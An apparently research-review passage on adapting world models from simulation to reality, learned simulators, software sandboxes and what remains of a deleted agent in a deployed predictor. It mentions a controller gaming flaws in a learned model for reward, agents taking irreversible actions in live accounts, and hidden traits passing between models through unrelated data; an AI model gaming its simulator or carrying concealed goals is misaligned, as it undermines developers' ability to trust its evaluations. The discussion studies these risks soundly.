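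This complicates predictor-only deployment. Developers who strip SimDist down to a predictor would delete the reward model, the value model and the policy, which were learned well enough in simulation to use immediately outside it. They would keep the encoder and the dynamics model, but the dynamics model is the part that was inaccurate after training in simulation. Removing the agent therefore doesn't remove the need for real data, and may increase that need, because a predictor can't replan.

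SimDist also collected its real data by pursuing the task on the robot, so it was already acting as an agent outside the simulator before any release. The dynamics loss doesn't require this, however. Levy and colleagues point out that the model can learn from any real trajectory, including human demonstrations and aimless play. They didn't test a dynamics model corrected only with data from people, but an earlier project tested something close to it.

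### Learning a correction from human driving

Lanier, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting World Models with Latent-State Dynamics Residuals*, leave the simulator-trained model entirely alone and train a small second network to correct it. Their system, ReDRAW, represents the next latent state as a set of categories. The original model gives each category a score u, the second network adds a correction e that depends on the current state and action, and the softmax function turns the totals into probabilities:

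p(next state) = softmax(u + e)

Suppose a category has two values, "the wheel grips" and "the wheel slips", which the simulator-trained model scores 2 and 0. The softmax gives gripping a probability of 88%. If the real floor is slippery, the second network can learn to add −3 to the first score, which reduces the probability of gripping to 27%. Everything else the model learned in simulation stays as it was.

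The real-world test used a small wheeled robot that had to follow a lane around a track. The simulated phase consisted of 600,000 random actions and 1.4 million steps of curiosity-driven exploration with Plan2Explore. A person then drove the real robot for about 17 minutes, mixing skilled driving with random but safe actions. Lanier and colleagues fitted the correction to this reward-free data, trained a policy inside the corrected model and ran it on the robot. The robot stayed much closer to the centre of the lane than it did with a policy trained without real data. When they reversed the robot's controls, ReDRAW was the only method that still completed laps, in about 24 seconds each.

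Of the systems described here that start in a simulator, ReDRAW comes closest to keeping agency inside it. The exploring agent acted only in simulation, and a human collected the real data. Developers who wanted only a predictor could have stopped before training the final policy. But the results are driving scores, which don't measure how accurately the corrected model would predict the outcomes of manoeuvres nobody drove.

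In Lanier and colleagues' simulated tests, ReDRAW adapted reliably to changes such as added wind when trained on 40,000 steps from an expert, but only occasionally when trained on the same number of random actions. With 10,000 expert steps, it sometimes overfitted. They suggest mixing expert and random actions, as in the driving data. They also warn that the method may be able to learn only simple changes from so little data.

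A learned correction can fix some errors that adjusting a simulator's parameters cannot. Offline domain randomization could fit only a single value of friction to the oily warehouse floor, and no value worked at every speed. The correction needed there is the real distance minus the predicted one, which is +0.17 m at 1 m/s, zero at 2 m/s and −1.36 m at 4 m/s. A network trained on all three pushes can learn this pattern even if nobody knows about the oil. But the correction is reliable only for the kinds of action that somebody has tried. If the data stop at 2 m/s, a straight line through the first two corrections gives −0.34 m at 4 m/s, so the forecast is 2.38 m when the block actually travels 1.36 m.

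### When lower prediction error does not help

Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models*, reduced the real data to three short episodes with a total of 24 images. Their robot used a planner and a pretrained world model to push a box toward a marker, and succeeded in 86.7% of trials. Success fell to 0% when the team hid a weight in one side of the box, and to 3.3% with a cloth under half of the track. They trained small networks to correct the model inside the predictor and at its output. Success rose to 90% with the hidden weight and 100% with the cloth.

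As a control, the team trained a second correction in simulation in the same way, but on a box with no hidden weight. On 306 new episodes, it reduced prediction error 95% as much as the first correction did for the side camera and 72% as much for the wrist camera. But a planner using it to push the weighted box succeeded in only 6% of trials, compared with 72% when using the correction trained on that box.

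One possible explanation is that the error is averaged over the whole image. Most of the image is table and background, so a correction can lower the average by improving those parts while still getting the box's rotation wrong. Suliga and colleagues did not identify the cause. Whatever the cause, developers who release only a predictor can't rely on average error and need to test whether the model correctly predicts how outcomes differ between actions.

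The corrections were also specific to the box and setting they were trained on. The one trained for the weighted box reduced success on the ordinary box from 85.3% to 54%. A correction learned in simulation gave 0% success on the real robot, and one learned on the real robot gave at most 10% in simulation. The networks had not learned general physics, so a predictor for many users might need a separate correction for each user.

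The robot's sensors also may not show what caused an outcome. If a walking robot steps on an unseen rock, its earlier observations give the model no warning, and a standard model averages over the possible results. *World Translation* (Yao, Chang and Chen, 2026) uses the simulator to fill in the missing information. The system takes a simulated step in which the foot hits a rock, extracts a code for what happened, translates the code into its real-world equivalent and reconstructs the real outcome.

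Yao and colleagues tested this on prediction, using a second simulator in place of reality. For a humanoid robot on uneven ground, the single-step prediction error was 0.035, compared with 0.119 for a model that used only the current observation and action. The method makes simulation more realistic, but someone still has to add any objects the simulator lacks. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot recover things that exist in reality but have no counterpart in the simulator, such as a payload nobody modelled.

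### Letting the learner act

Some researchers skip the simulator. In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) ran the Dreamer algorithm directly on four robots, each of which improved its world model and policy while it acted. A four-legged robot that started on its back learned in an hour to roll over, stand and walk. When the team began pushing it with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to get up quickly after hard ones. Two robot arms learned in 8 to 10 hours to move objects between bins, and one handled a soft object that would have been hard to simulate.

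The advantage of this approach is that the model keeps up with changes. One robot arm stood near large windows, and its performance collapsed when the sun rose and cast sharp shadows. Performance recovered after about five hours of further learning, which would not have happened with a model frozen the night before. The disadvantages are that hours of trial and error wear out the hardware, and people have to supervise. The team filtered the motor commands to protect the walking robot and stepped in whenever it reached the edge of its training area.

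The evidence from *DayDreamer* is almost entirely about how well the robots performed their tasks. *DayDreamer* also includes a few of the model's imagined sequences, and in one of them an orange ball turns into a green one. The arm was rewarded for picking up balls and dropping them in the other bin, whatever their colour, so this error may not have reduced its reward. But a user who relied on the model to predict where the orange ball would end up would get a wrong answer.

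In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) use a simulator to decide how the learner should explore in reality. They argue that exploring takes less precision than succeeding at the task. A policy trained to push a puck to the edge of a table may miss slightly on the real robot and learn nothing useful, but one trained to knock the puck around in various ways will still hit it.

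Their theoretical example resembles a combination lock. An episode has 20 steps, with two possible actions at each. The simulator and reality differ in only one state, which the robot reaches by choosing the first action 19 times in a row. In the simulator, the best policy always chooses the second action, so it never gets near that state. A robot acting at random would get there about once in 524,000 episodes. But the simulator accurately models the path there, so a policy trained in simulation to visit every state will reach it on the real robot at the first attempt.

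Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this approach can reduce the number of real episodes needed from exponential to polynomial, but only under strict conditions. With two actions and 20 steps, the simulator's transition probabilities can be off by at most 0.0001 even in the most favourable case, and the number of episodes the theorem requires grows with the sixteenth power of the episode length. They also prove that a policy can explore the simulator thoroughly and still never take the action in the real world that would reveal how it differs from the simulator, so their method adds random actions at the end of each exploratory run.

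An experiment on a real arm compared 15 exploratory policies with a single policy trained to do the task. Both approaches continued to learn on the robot. The exploratory approach learned to push the puck to the edge in all six runs, while the single-policy approach never did, even though the simulator had randomized friction. This is also evidence about acting, but it is relevant to prediction because the successful runs produced much more data on how the puck moves. The exploratory policies were still agents in the real world, with rewards for varied behaviour as well as for the task.

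### Collecting data without a goal

*V-JEPA 2* (2025), at the other extreme, required no new robot data. Its action-conditioned version learned from Droid, an existing collection of recordings of people remotely controlling a robot arm. The developers kept clips of at least four seconds, about 23,000 trajectories totaling less than 62 hours. They included both failures and successes and ignored all information about tasks and rewards. They worked out each action from the change in the gripper's position between consecutive frames.

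Only the planner used a goal. It searched for the actions whose predicted outcome looked most like a picture of the desired result. In the two test laboratories, neither of which was in the recordings, the system picked up a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%. In a simple check of single movements, the action the model matched to a goal image had the right direction but only about half the right size. A planner can make up the difference with a second movement, which a predictor can't do. The model was also sensitive to the camera's position, so the developers tried several before finding one that worked.

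*PlayPolicy* (He, Dou and colleagues, 2026) combines human and autonomous data collection. A person plays with a cube through a robot hand for a few minutes, with no particular aim. A policy learns to imitate this play, then continues for hours without the person. The policy is not an agent in the sense used here, because it selects actions without pursuing a goal. *PlayWorld* uses general-purpose robot policies from the start, with no human play.

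He and colleagues report that the world model's predictions on unseen data improved steadily as the real dataset grew from half an hour to five hours. When the policy imitated human play without a goal, the cube came within 0.6 radians (34°) of a requested orientation in 38% of trials, compared with 11% when the hand rotated the cube at random at the same average speed. Adding a planner and a goal raised this to 90%. Developers who want only a predictor can stop before that step, but their data will cover only the kinds of contact that appeared in the human play.

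A fixed script involves even less autonomy. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) uses a simulator to find the sequence of commands that would reveal the most about a robot's unknown parameters. An existing policy, left unchanged for safety, then carries out the sequence on the real robot. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) also optimizes commands for legged robots. Both measure how informative a sequence is by its Fisher information, which is large when a small change in a parameter would noticeably change the outcome.

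For the sliding block, the smallest possible uncertainty in an unbiased estimate of μ from one push is

uncertainty in μ = (uncertainty in distance) × 2gμ²/v²

If μ is about 0.3 and the operators can measure distance to within 1 cm, a push at 1 m/s determines μ to within 0.018 and a push at 4 m/s to within 0.001. The best script for measuring μ would therefore make every push at 4 m/s. On the oily floor, that script would give μ = 0.60 every time, and nobody would discover that the friction formula was wrong. A script optimized to measure known parameters can fail to reveal a missing mechanism, so it should include some variety that the calculation doesn't call for.

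People can also run experiments selected using the model. If the developers train one network on dry floors and another on oily ones, the networks' predictions will differ most for fast pushes. The developers can list the pushes for which the predictions differ, and a person can decide which are safe and carry them out. The team that tested its humanoid model with virtual-reality headsets worked in a similar way.

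Proposed experiments give the system some influence over what people do. That influence is limited if a fixed formula, such as one measuring disagreement between networks, selects the experiments. It would be greater if developers trained the system to propose experiments that turned out well, but consequence-invariant training rules that out.

### Comparing who acts

Zhu and Cai argue that agency belongs to the whole configuration of model, software, environment and delegated authority. They ask what the system is allowed to change, how long its objectives persist and how directly its actions affect the world. The last column of this table applies those questions to the data collection period.

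| Who acts in the real world | Example | Real data | What the data can correct | How much agency returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody new | *V-JEPA 2* | Under 62 hours of old recordings | Effects of actions people have already tried | None |
| A human teleoperator | Lanier and colleagues | About 17 minutes | Simple changes in dynamics, where the person drove | None |
| A fixed script | *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* | One planned sequence of commands | Values of parameters the simulator already has | Little, since a fixed policy follows set commands |
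| Humans running proposed experiments | The oily warehouse floor | One push | Questions on which candidate models disagree | Some influence, which people can veto |
| A policy with no goal | He and colleagues | Half an hour to 5 hours | Effects of contact similar to human play | Hours of autonomous action, but no objective |
| The learning system itself | Suliga and colleagues, Levy and colleagues, Wu and colleagues | From 24 images to 10 hours | Errors about actions the system favours | Full agency while collection lasts |

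The amounts of data aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and the systems started with different knowledge. None of these experiments gave the same model equal amounts of data from each source and then tested its forecasts on unfamiliar actions, which is the comparison a developer of predictors would need.

Even so, the table weakens the argument that a learner must act for itself to correct its model. Human driving was enough for ReDRAW, and old recordings were enough to train *V-JEPA 2* to make useful predictions of what a robot arm does. Letting the system act does expose the actions it overrates, but this matters less for a predictor without a planner.

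Humans can't always collect the data. Levy and colleagues had no way to collect human demonstrations for their four-legged robot, which adjusts 12 joints 50 times a second. For a machine like this, some policy has to act in the real world, but it doesn't have to be the system that is learning. Developers can train a walking policy in simulation, freeze it, command it to walk at various speeds over various surfaces, and fit the world model to the recordings afterwards. The walking policy has a narrow goal and learns nothing from the real world, and the world model never controls the robot.

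## Learned simulators and software sandboxes

In most of the simulators described so far, engineers wrote the physics by hand. Developers now also use learned simulators, neural networks trained on recordings of an environment to simulate it. For computer tasks, they use software sandboxes, which are isolated machines where an agent's commands really run but can't affect anything outside.

A learned simulator takes recent images and an action and returns the next image, so it is an action-conditioned world model. Developers who have built one from recordings therefore already have a predictor, and may not have trained an agent to get it. However, they don't know how accurate it is for actions missing from the recordings.

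### A simulator made from a few hours of play

In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) built learned simulators for six tasks on a two-armed robot, including grasping a mug, threading a rope through clips and sweeping up a pile of small pieces. For each task, one person spent about six hours playing with the robot. This produced about 600 episodes of 20 seconds each, or a little over three hours of recorded movement.

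Training has two stages. First, an encoder learns to compress each 128-by-128-pixel image into a small grid of numbers, and a decoder learns to turn the grid back into an image. The team then freezes both and trains a dynamics network to predict the next grid from recent grids and actions. The decoder and the dynamics network are consistency models, which turn random noise into a clean result in very few steps, whereas an ordinary diffusion model needs many. Starting from noise also helps when an action has several possible results. If a dropped rope could fall left or right, a model that minimizes squared error will produce a blur between the two positions, while a consistency model can generate one of them.

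Each predicted image becomes part of the input for the next prediction, so small flaws can accumulate and ruin the video. To prevent this, the network trains on past images with a little noise added, so it learns to predict a clean next image from flawed ones. The finished simulator runs for more than ten minutes at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card.

A generated video can stay stable for ten minutes without accurately predicting what would happen. The team measured accuracy over 19.2 seconds by comparing the generated video with what really happened after the same actions. The mean squared pixel error was 0.005, compared with 0.012 for a community version of Dreamer 4 and 0.019 for an earlier NVIDIA model. This is direct evidence about prediction, but averaging over all pixels can hide errors in the few that show the object.

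The team also tested the simulator as a place to train policies. A person watched the generated video and steered the simulated robot through 100 demonstrations of each task, and several kinds of policy learned to imitate them. Wang and colleagues compared these policies with ones trained on 100 ordinary demonstrations:

| Policy | Average score, simulator data only | Average score, ordinary data only |
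|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

They call the results comparable. That is fair for the first two policies but generous for π0.5, which lost nearly 16 points. Each real-world score comes from only ten trials per task.

People chose all the actions in the simulator data, which probably helped. Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom controller learned to stop the monsters from firing because it earned points for surviving in a flawed model. A person demonstrating how to grasp a mug has no reason to look for such flaws, and a policy that imitates the person won't look for them either. The experiment therefore shows that the simulator is good enough for ordinary behaviour, but not that it would withstand an agent rewarded for its score.

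In a further test, policies trained on real data ran in both the simulator and the real world from the same 20 starting positions per task. The two sets of scores were strongly correlated, but the simulator's were slightly too high on three of the four tasks. Every starting position came from the simulator's training distribution, so the test didn't cover unfamiliar situations.

### Genie 3 and Cosmos 3

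Larger models are meant to simulate more than one table. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, released in August 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a user move through it at 24 frames per second. At release, its worlds stayed consistent for a few minutes. The limits DeepMind listed included a narrow range of actions and difficulty simulating several agents in the same world.

NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is an open model for robots and vehicles. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) reports that its training data included nearly a billion images, 400 million real and synthetic videos, and records of actions by humans and robots. The original version generates a whole clip at once, using later frames to help generate earlier ones. An interactive simulator can't do this because the user hasn't chosen the later actions yet.

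*Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026), NVIDIA's November technical report, explains how the company converted the model. The new versions generate short chunks of video in order, and each chunk can draw only on itself and earlier ones. NVIDIA also trained these versions to continue from their own output.

One of the converted models, for two-armed robots, predicts what the robot's actions will do. Another takes the output of a conventional simulator, which handles the physics and tracks where everything is, and turns it into realistic video. This second design reduces the observation gap but not the transition gap. If the conventional simulator has the wrong friction for the warehouse floor, Cosmos will produce a lifelike video of a block stopping in the wrong place.

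Learned simulators that run at interactive speed can need many chips and produce worse images. Park (2026), in *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션*, a Korean summary of the release, reports that the robot model reaches 48.1 frames per second on one data-centre chip, but the driving model reaches only 16.7 with seven cameras and a laser scanner, even on 16 chips. The driving model also scores lower on image quality than the slower model it came from, and on some measures lower than NVIDIA's previous generation.

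The chunks limit how quickly a policy can react. Each chunk in the driving model covers 0.4 seconds, and the model needs all the controls for a chunk before generating any of that chunk. A car at 30 m/s travels 12 metres in that time. If a pedestrian steps out at the start of a chunk, the driving policy can't brake until the next one.

NVIDIA tested image quality, speed and how closely the video follows the controls. It says separate validation is needed to establish whether the models are good enough for training or testing policies. The same caution should apply to using them as predictors.

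Other companies base their simulators on particular real places. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes how SceniX, which joined World Labs in July 2026, turns one real task into many controllable simulated versions. Measuring the real scene should reduce errors in shape and appearance, but a scan doesn't show properties such as the weight of a sealed box.

### A learned simulator can only repeat what its recordings contain

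Suppose the warehouse operators train a simulator on their log of ten million pushes, nearly all of which ended at the one-metre mark. They then let an agent act in it. The agent tries a push at 2.8 m/s on the smooth floor a million times, and each time the simulated block slides one metre, when a real block would slide two. A second world model trained on the agent's records will learn the same mistake, from a million records that appear to confirm it.

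Training a world model inside a learned simulator is circular. The agent's actions are new, but a network trained only on recordings generates the results, so the results contain no new information about the world. For a developer who wants a predictor, acting inside a learned simulator is useful mainly for finding weak spots where real data is needed.

A hand-written simulator's friction formula covers pushes that nobody recorded, but it omits the effect of oil that nobody knows about. A learned simulator trained on recordings at several speeds will reproduce that effect without anyone having to identify the oil. Switching from a hand-written simulator to a learned one therefore reduces the risk of missing a mechanism but adds the risk of wrong predictions for actions that were not recorded.

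Large learned simulators can combine what they learned from recordings in new ways, so the recordings don't have to include every situation. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) describes WorldGym, a system whose users can test robots on new tasks by editing objects into the starting image. If somebody adds a glass vase, the model may correctly predict that it will break when dropped, because the recordings showed other glass breaking. But the recordings still have to contain the relevant physics somewhere, and the model has to apply it in the right situations.

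### Why simulators trained on successes predict success

Robot recordings over-represent successful attempts, because operators usually start from a good position, do the task properly and keep the recording if it worked. *WALL-SS* (2026), a technical report from the company X Square Robot on a learned simulator of the same name, explains that if the gripper nearly always closes just before a successful lift in the data, a model can learn that closing the gripper attaches the object. The model may then show an object jumping across a visible gap into the gripper, which the report calls a "magnet-like grasp".

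To counter this, the company added recordings of failures and recoveries to a collection that includes about a million trajectories from more than 100 robots. Some came from operators who took over as soon as a policy began to go wrong. Others came in pairs, in which a policy made a mistake and the operator then returned the robot to roughly its position before the mistake and performed the task correctly. Both recordings have the same goal and nearly the same scene, so the model can learn to link the different results to the different actions. The match is imperfect because operators can't put every object back in exactly the same position.

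The company also trained the model with reinforcement learning, rewarding generated videos for following the commanded actions and staying consistent over time. It left task success out of the reward, which was sensible because a simulator rewarded for success would learn to generate more successes. Two frozen networks scored the videos, and the reward did not depend on what anyone did with them, so this stage is compatible with consequence-invariant training.

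In X Square Robot's comparison of video models, WALL-SS and the general-purpose Cosmos 3 Nano had almost the same image quality, at 0.697 and 0.693. But they scored 0.290 and 0.044 on a measure of whether different actions from the same starting image lead to different videos. The comparison favours WALL-SS, because X Square Robot built the benchmark from its own mixture of data and didn't test NVIDIA's interactive versions. It still shows that a model can generate realistic video that barely depends on the action.

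The most informative test compared 600 pairs of attempts. Five versions of a robot policy tried six tasks from 20 starting positions each, once on a real robot and once inside WALL-SS. The report's figures give these counts:

| | Success in the simulator | Failure in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the real robot | 240 | 28 |
| Failure on the real robot | 45 | 287 |

The simulator's overall success rate was 47.5%, close to the real 44.7%, but it got 73 of the 600 individual outcomes wrong, or about 12%. The 45 false successes and 28 false failures partly cancel out in the overall rate. The evaluators counted a video as a failure if it broke down completely, so some of the 287 matching failures may come from broken videos rather than correct predictions.

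The errors stop cancelling out when a policy is much better or worse than average. Suppose the simulator shows success for 13.6% of real failures and 89.6% of real successes, whichever policy is acting. A policy that really succeeds 10% of the time will then appear to succeed 21% of the time, and one that really succeeds 90% of the time will appear to succeed 82% of the time. The company's data show a milder version of this pattern, with WALL-SS overestimating the weaker policies. It still identified the best of the five policies on four of the six tasks.

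Most of the simulator's overestimate came from contact between objects. Its success rate was about right for grasping but 12 points too high for inserting one object into another. Contact is also one of the main weaknesses of hand-written simulators. Learning from recordings helps a simulator reproduce friction and soft materials that engineers would struggle to describe, but a millimetre gap between a ring and a rod may be hard to see in the video.

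The 600 pairs are better evidence about prediction than most sim-to-real experiments, because each one compares a forecast with a real outcome. But policies trying to complete their tasks chose all the actions, so the results don't show how reliable a predictor's answer would be if a user asked what happens when the robot pulls the rod sideways.

### Where the code really runs

In a software sandbox, the physical gap nearly disappears. If the sandbox runs the same version of Python as a company's servers, a function that adds up a list gives the same answer in both.

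A world model can learn from records of code running. Meta trained its Code World Model (2025), a language model with 32 billion parameters, on ordinary text and code, traces from Python programs, and records of agents working in containers. Containers are isolated packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. A trace shows how a program's variables change from line to line. For a program that adds 3 and then 5 to a running total, the trace gives the total as 0, then 3, then 8. Each line of code serves as an action, and the new values are the next observation. Alibaba's Qwen-AgentWorld (2026) also learns from traces of actions in computing environments.

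Meta's headline result, achieved with extra computation at test time, was a score of 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs from open-source projects. The score measures how well the model repairs software. It is only indirect evidence that the model can predict what a program will do, because a model can fix many bugs by recognizing familiar patterns.

Sandboxes are especially good at providing the data a predictor needs. Developers can run the same function on any input, including inputs no customer would enter. They can also restore a saved state of the whole machine and try a different command, which lets them compare actions exactly. The paired robot recordings for WALL-SS could only approximate this comparison.

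Training a predictor may seem pointless where a sandbox is available, since users could run the code instead. Running it is also more reliable, because a model's errors add up over a long trace, and one wrong value can make the predicted execution take a different branch.

But running code can be slow or expensive. Yang points out that in machine-learning engineering, a single action such as training a model can take days. A predictor that estimates the result in seconds would be useful even if it were sometimes wrong, and developers could check its most important predictions by running the code.

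### What the sandbox leaves out

Much of what software does depends on things outside the machine. Liu and colleagues list many differences between training environments and live services. A request to another service usually succeeds at once in training, but in reality it may time out or return half the data. Real collections of tools also contain near-duplicates, and some tools charge fees that the agent should take into account.

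These differences can ruin a forecast even if each one is rare. Suppose a job makes 100 requests to live services, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing. Then 63% of jobs will have at least one failed request. A predictor trained in a sandbox where every request succeeds will forecast no failures. Liu and colleagues recommend a software version of domain randomization, in which developers inject timouts, incomplete replies and misleading tools. This would teach the predictor that failures happen, but its forecast would be accurate only if the developers got the failure rate roughly right.

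Anyone who designs a sandbox by imagining what could go wrong will also find it hard to guess which differences matter. In the multilingual tests of tool use that Liu and colleagues cite, all five models made more errors in Igbo, a Nigerian language, than in English. But they made fewer in Igbo than in Hindi, and the most in Chinese, even though Igbo has the least training data. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate, for example, was 10% in English, 18% in Igbo, 40% in Hindi and 49.5% in Chinese.

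Code that works for one customer can fail when several use it at once. Suppose an online shop's program checks that an item is in stock, spends 50 milliseconds processing the payment and then reduces the stock by one. If a second customer checks during those 50 milliseconds, the shop can sell its last item twice. When one customer a minute arrives at random, the chance that someone else checks during a given payment is about 1 in 1,200. With 20 customers a second, it is 63%. A sandbox with a single simulated customer would never show the problem, even though it runs the same code. Developers can add simulated traffic, but they have to know how many customers to expect and how they behave.

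Websites are harder to reproduce than a company's own software. Developers can save copies of the pages, but they usually can't copy the programs on the site's servers, so they have to write their own code for what happens after a click on "buy". The real site will also change. A predictor trained on a copy from March may be wrong about where a button leads in June, and tests in the sandbox wouldn't reveal the error.

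### Simulated users

Developers often use simulated users in place of people. These are language models instructed to play a part, such as a customer who wants a refund. A simulated user is a learned simulator of a person, trained on human writing in place of recordings, and it has the same circularity. An agent can talk to any number of simulated customers without learning anything about real ones that wasn't already in the language model or its instructions.

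The simulated customer's instructions are a further problem, because they typically supply a clear goal and the facts needed to reach it, such as an order number. Real customers may have lost the order number, want two incompatible things or stop replying. Suppose a company's support agent asks five questions before it issues a refund, and one in ten of the remaining real customers gives up at each question. Only 59% will reach the end. If the simulated customers answer every question, a predictor trained on them will predict that all customers will reach the end, and training an agent on them will give it no incentive to ask fewer questions.

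Developers could correct the dropout rate with records from real customers. This works as long as the company keeps asking the same questions. The old records don't show how customers would respond to a new procedure, and a small trial with real customers would be much better evidence of that than a large one with simulated customers.

Sandboxes also lack real stakes, by design. They can replace a bank account with a fake one and intercept every email. Yang argues that agents shouldn't learn in live user accounts, where they could move real money or do things that nobody can undo, and proposes that they practise mostly in a world model and only occasionally in reality. But this isolation means that the record covers only what happens inside the sandbox. It can show that an email was sent, but not whether the recipient replied, complained or called a lawyer.

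### Where a sandbox is close to the real thing

How much to trust a simulator depends on the kind of question. The following table puts the domains in rough order, starting with those where simulated and real outcomes are the same:

| Domain | What produces the simulated outcome | What is most likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Board games and formal proofs | The actual rules | Nothing, if the rules are complete |
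| Self-contained programs | The actual code | Differences in software versions, hardware or timing |
| A company's online service | The actual code, with artificial traffic | Failures elsewhere, and the number and timing of users |
| Other people's websites | Saved pages and substitute programs | Hidden server behaviour and later changes |
| Robots doing familiar tasks | A network trained on recordings, or approximate physics | Contact between objects, and actions nobody recorded |
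| Customers, colleagues and markets | Language models playing people | Almost anything that depends on motives or circumstances |

Many practical questions belong to several rows. Suppose the online shop wants to know what would happen if it raised its prices by 10%. A sandbox can show almost with certainty whether the new prices would appear on the right pages and whether the checkout would charge the right amount, but not how many customers would still buy. If a single predictor presents both forecasts as equally certain, users may trust the sales forecast because the software forecast has always been right. Developers can reduce this risk by testing and reporting accuracy separately for each kind of question.

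## What remains of the agent in the deployed model

Before release, developers delete the agent's policy, planner and reward and keep the world model. Deleting these parts doesn't undo their effects on the model. The agent's goals may have shaped the model's internal states, and its behavior certainly shaped the data. Anyone who obtains the model can also attach a new goal and planner to it.

### Training signals that reach the world model

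Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. When a policy reads a world model's internal states, the loss that trains the policy to choose good actions can also adjust the world model. Developers can prevent this, since they can block any loss from changing any part of the system.

Dreamer's world model learns to predict images, rewards and whether the episode will continue. The policy and the value function read the model's latent states, but Dreamer's developers prevent their losses from changing the model. Reward prediction does shape the latent states, so they include information about things that affect reward, even when those things occupy only a few pixels. The model therefore retains information about the agent's task, but not a preference for high rewards, because the loss penalizes errors in predicting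 low rewards as well as high ones.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019 for board games and Atari video games, has a model that predicts the reward, the value and the moves a search would favour for several steps ahead, but never images. Training on errors in all three predictions shapes the model's internal states. TD-MPC, a 2022 system for simulated robots, has a model that predicts rewards, values and its own next internal state, while the policy is trained separately. SimDist trains its model on the sum of its value, imitation and dynamics errors, and its value model worked on a real robot without any change.

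| System | What shapes the model's internal states | What they owe to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Images, rewards, end of episode | Attention to whatever affects reward |
| TD-MPC | Next internal state, rewards, values | The agent's estimates of future reward |
| MuZero | Rewards, values, moves favoured by search | Estimates of future reward and choices of action |

Suppose a warehouse agent earns a reward whenever a block stops within 5 cm of the one-metre mark, and the episode then ends. On the smooth floor, a push at 2.0 m/s earns the reward, while pushes at 2.8 and 3.5 m/s send the block 2.0 and 3.1 metres and earn nothing. Dreamer's model has to distinguish all three results because the images differ, but MuZero's only has to distinguish the success from the failures. MuZero's model may therefore contain no information about which push would send the block into somebody standing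 three metres away.

A model like MuZero's predicts less accurately and retains more of the agent. A value is the reward the agent can expect under its own policy, so internal states trained to predict values depend on the agent's goal. Deleting the layers that output moves leaves those states in place, and a small new network could probably recover the moves from them.

Developers could test for this by training such a network, but they would need a comparison, because any model that represents a situation well makes it easier to imitate someone acting in it. They could train a second model on the same records using prediction losses alone. If the network were more accurate with the deployed model than with the second one, that would be evidence of a leftover agent.

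Some systems have no separate policy to delete. Zhu explains that a single network can provide both a world model and a policy, depending on its input and what it has to predict. Releasing the world model then means releasing the network that acted in the simulator, and hiding its action output doesn't change its weights.

### The agent's habits as default assumptions

Even a model trained only on prediction losses learns from situations the agent chose. This leaves gaps in coverage, and it also causes trouble when a user's question doesn't specify an action. A model that accepts such questions will average over the actions the agent tended to take:

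p(next observation | history) = Σ_a π(a | history) × p(next observation | history, a)

Here π is the policy that the developers deleted. Suppose the agent pushed blocks on the smooth floor at 2.0 m/s 95% of the time and at 2.8 m/s the rest of the time. The model will predict that the next block will slide 1.07 m on average. If a new operator chooses the faster push half the time, the real average will be 1.51 m.

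The forecast has no goal, but it is correct only if something like the agent is choosing the actions. That assumption is dangerous in questions about safety. For example, a model trained on an agent that always brakes for pedestrians may predict that a car will stop even if nobody is braking. Users can avoid this error by specifying every action, including doing nothing, and developers can make the model reject questions that leave an action unspecified.

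### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Language models can also pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reported this effect, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything other than numbers and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never receives the instruction about owls, but it often names the owl as its favourite animal.

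The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains why by treating a network's weights as a point in space. Suppose training has given the teacher its trait by moving it a short distance ε from the shared starting point, in a direction Δ of length 1. Training on the teacher's data then moves the student from the same starting point by a step δ. The student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

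‖δ‖² − 2ε(δ·Δ)

If ε is 0.1 and the student takes a step of length 0.02 at an angle of 60° to Δ, then δ·Δ is 0.01 and the squared distance to the teacher changes by 0.0004 − 0.002 = −0.0016, so the student is now closer to the teacher even though the data contained only numbers.

Imitation tends to produce steps like this because the teacher's outputs differ from the student's only as a result of the teacher's move along Δ. A small step that makes the outputs more alike will therefore usually point partly along Δ. If the student starts from different weights, the same direction has a different effect on its behaviour, and the argument no longer holds.

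Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with LoRA, a training method that learns a compact correction to the weights instead of changing them all. The effect also depended on context. With the default instructions used in training, one student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about favourite animals. Without any instructions, it did so in 12.9%, not far above the original model's 8.9%.

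Feng and colleagues dispute part of this. They tuned the learning rate separately for each size of correction and found that the most compact corrections transferred traits best. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with the most compact correction named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. But transfer increased with the amount of data, and full training needed orders of magnitude more data than a compact correction to transfer a trait. Developers usually train all of a world model's weights, which makes transfer less likely, but they also use far more data than most of these experiments did.

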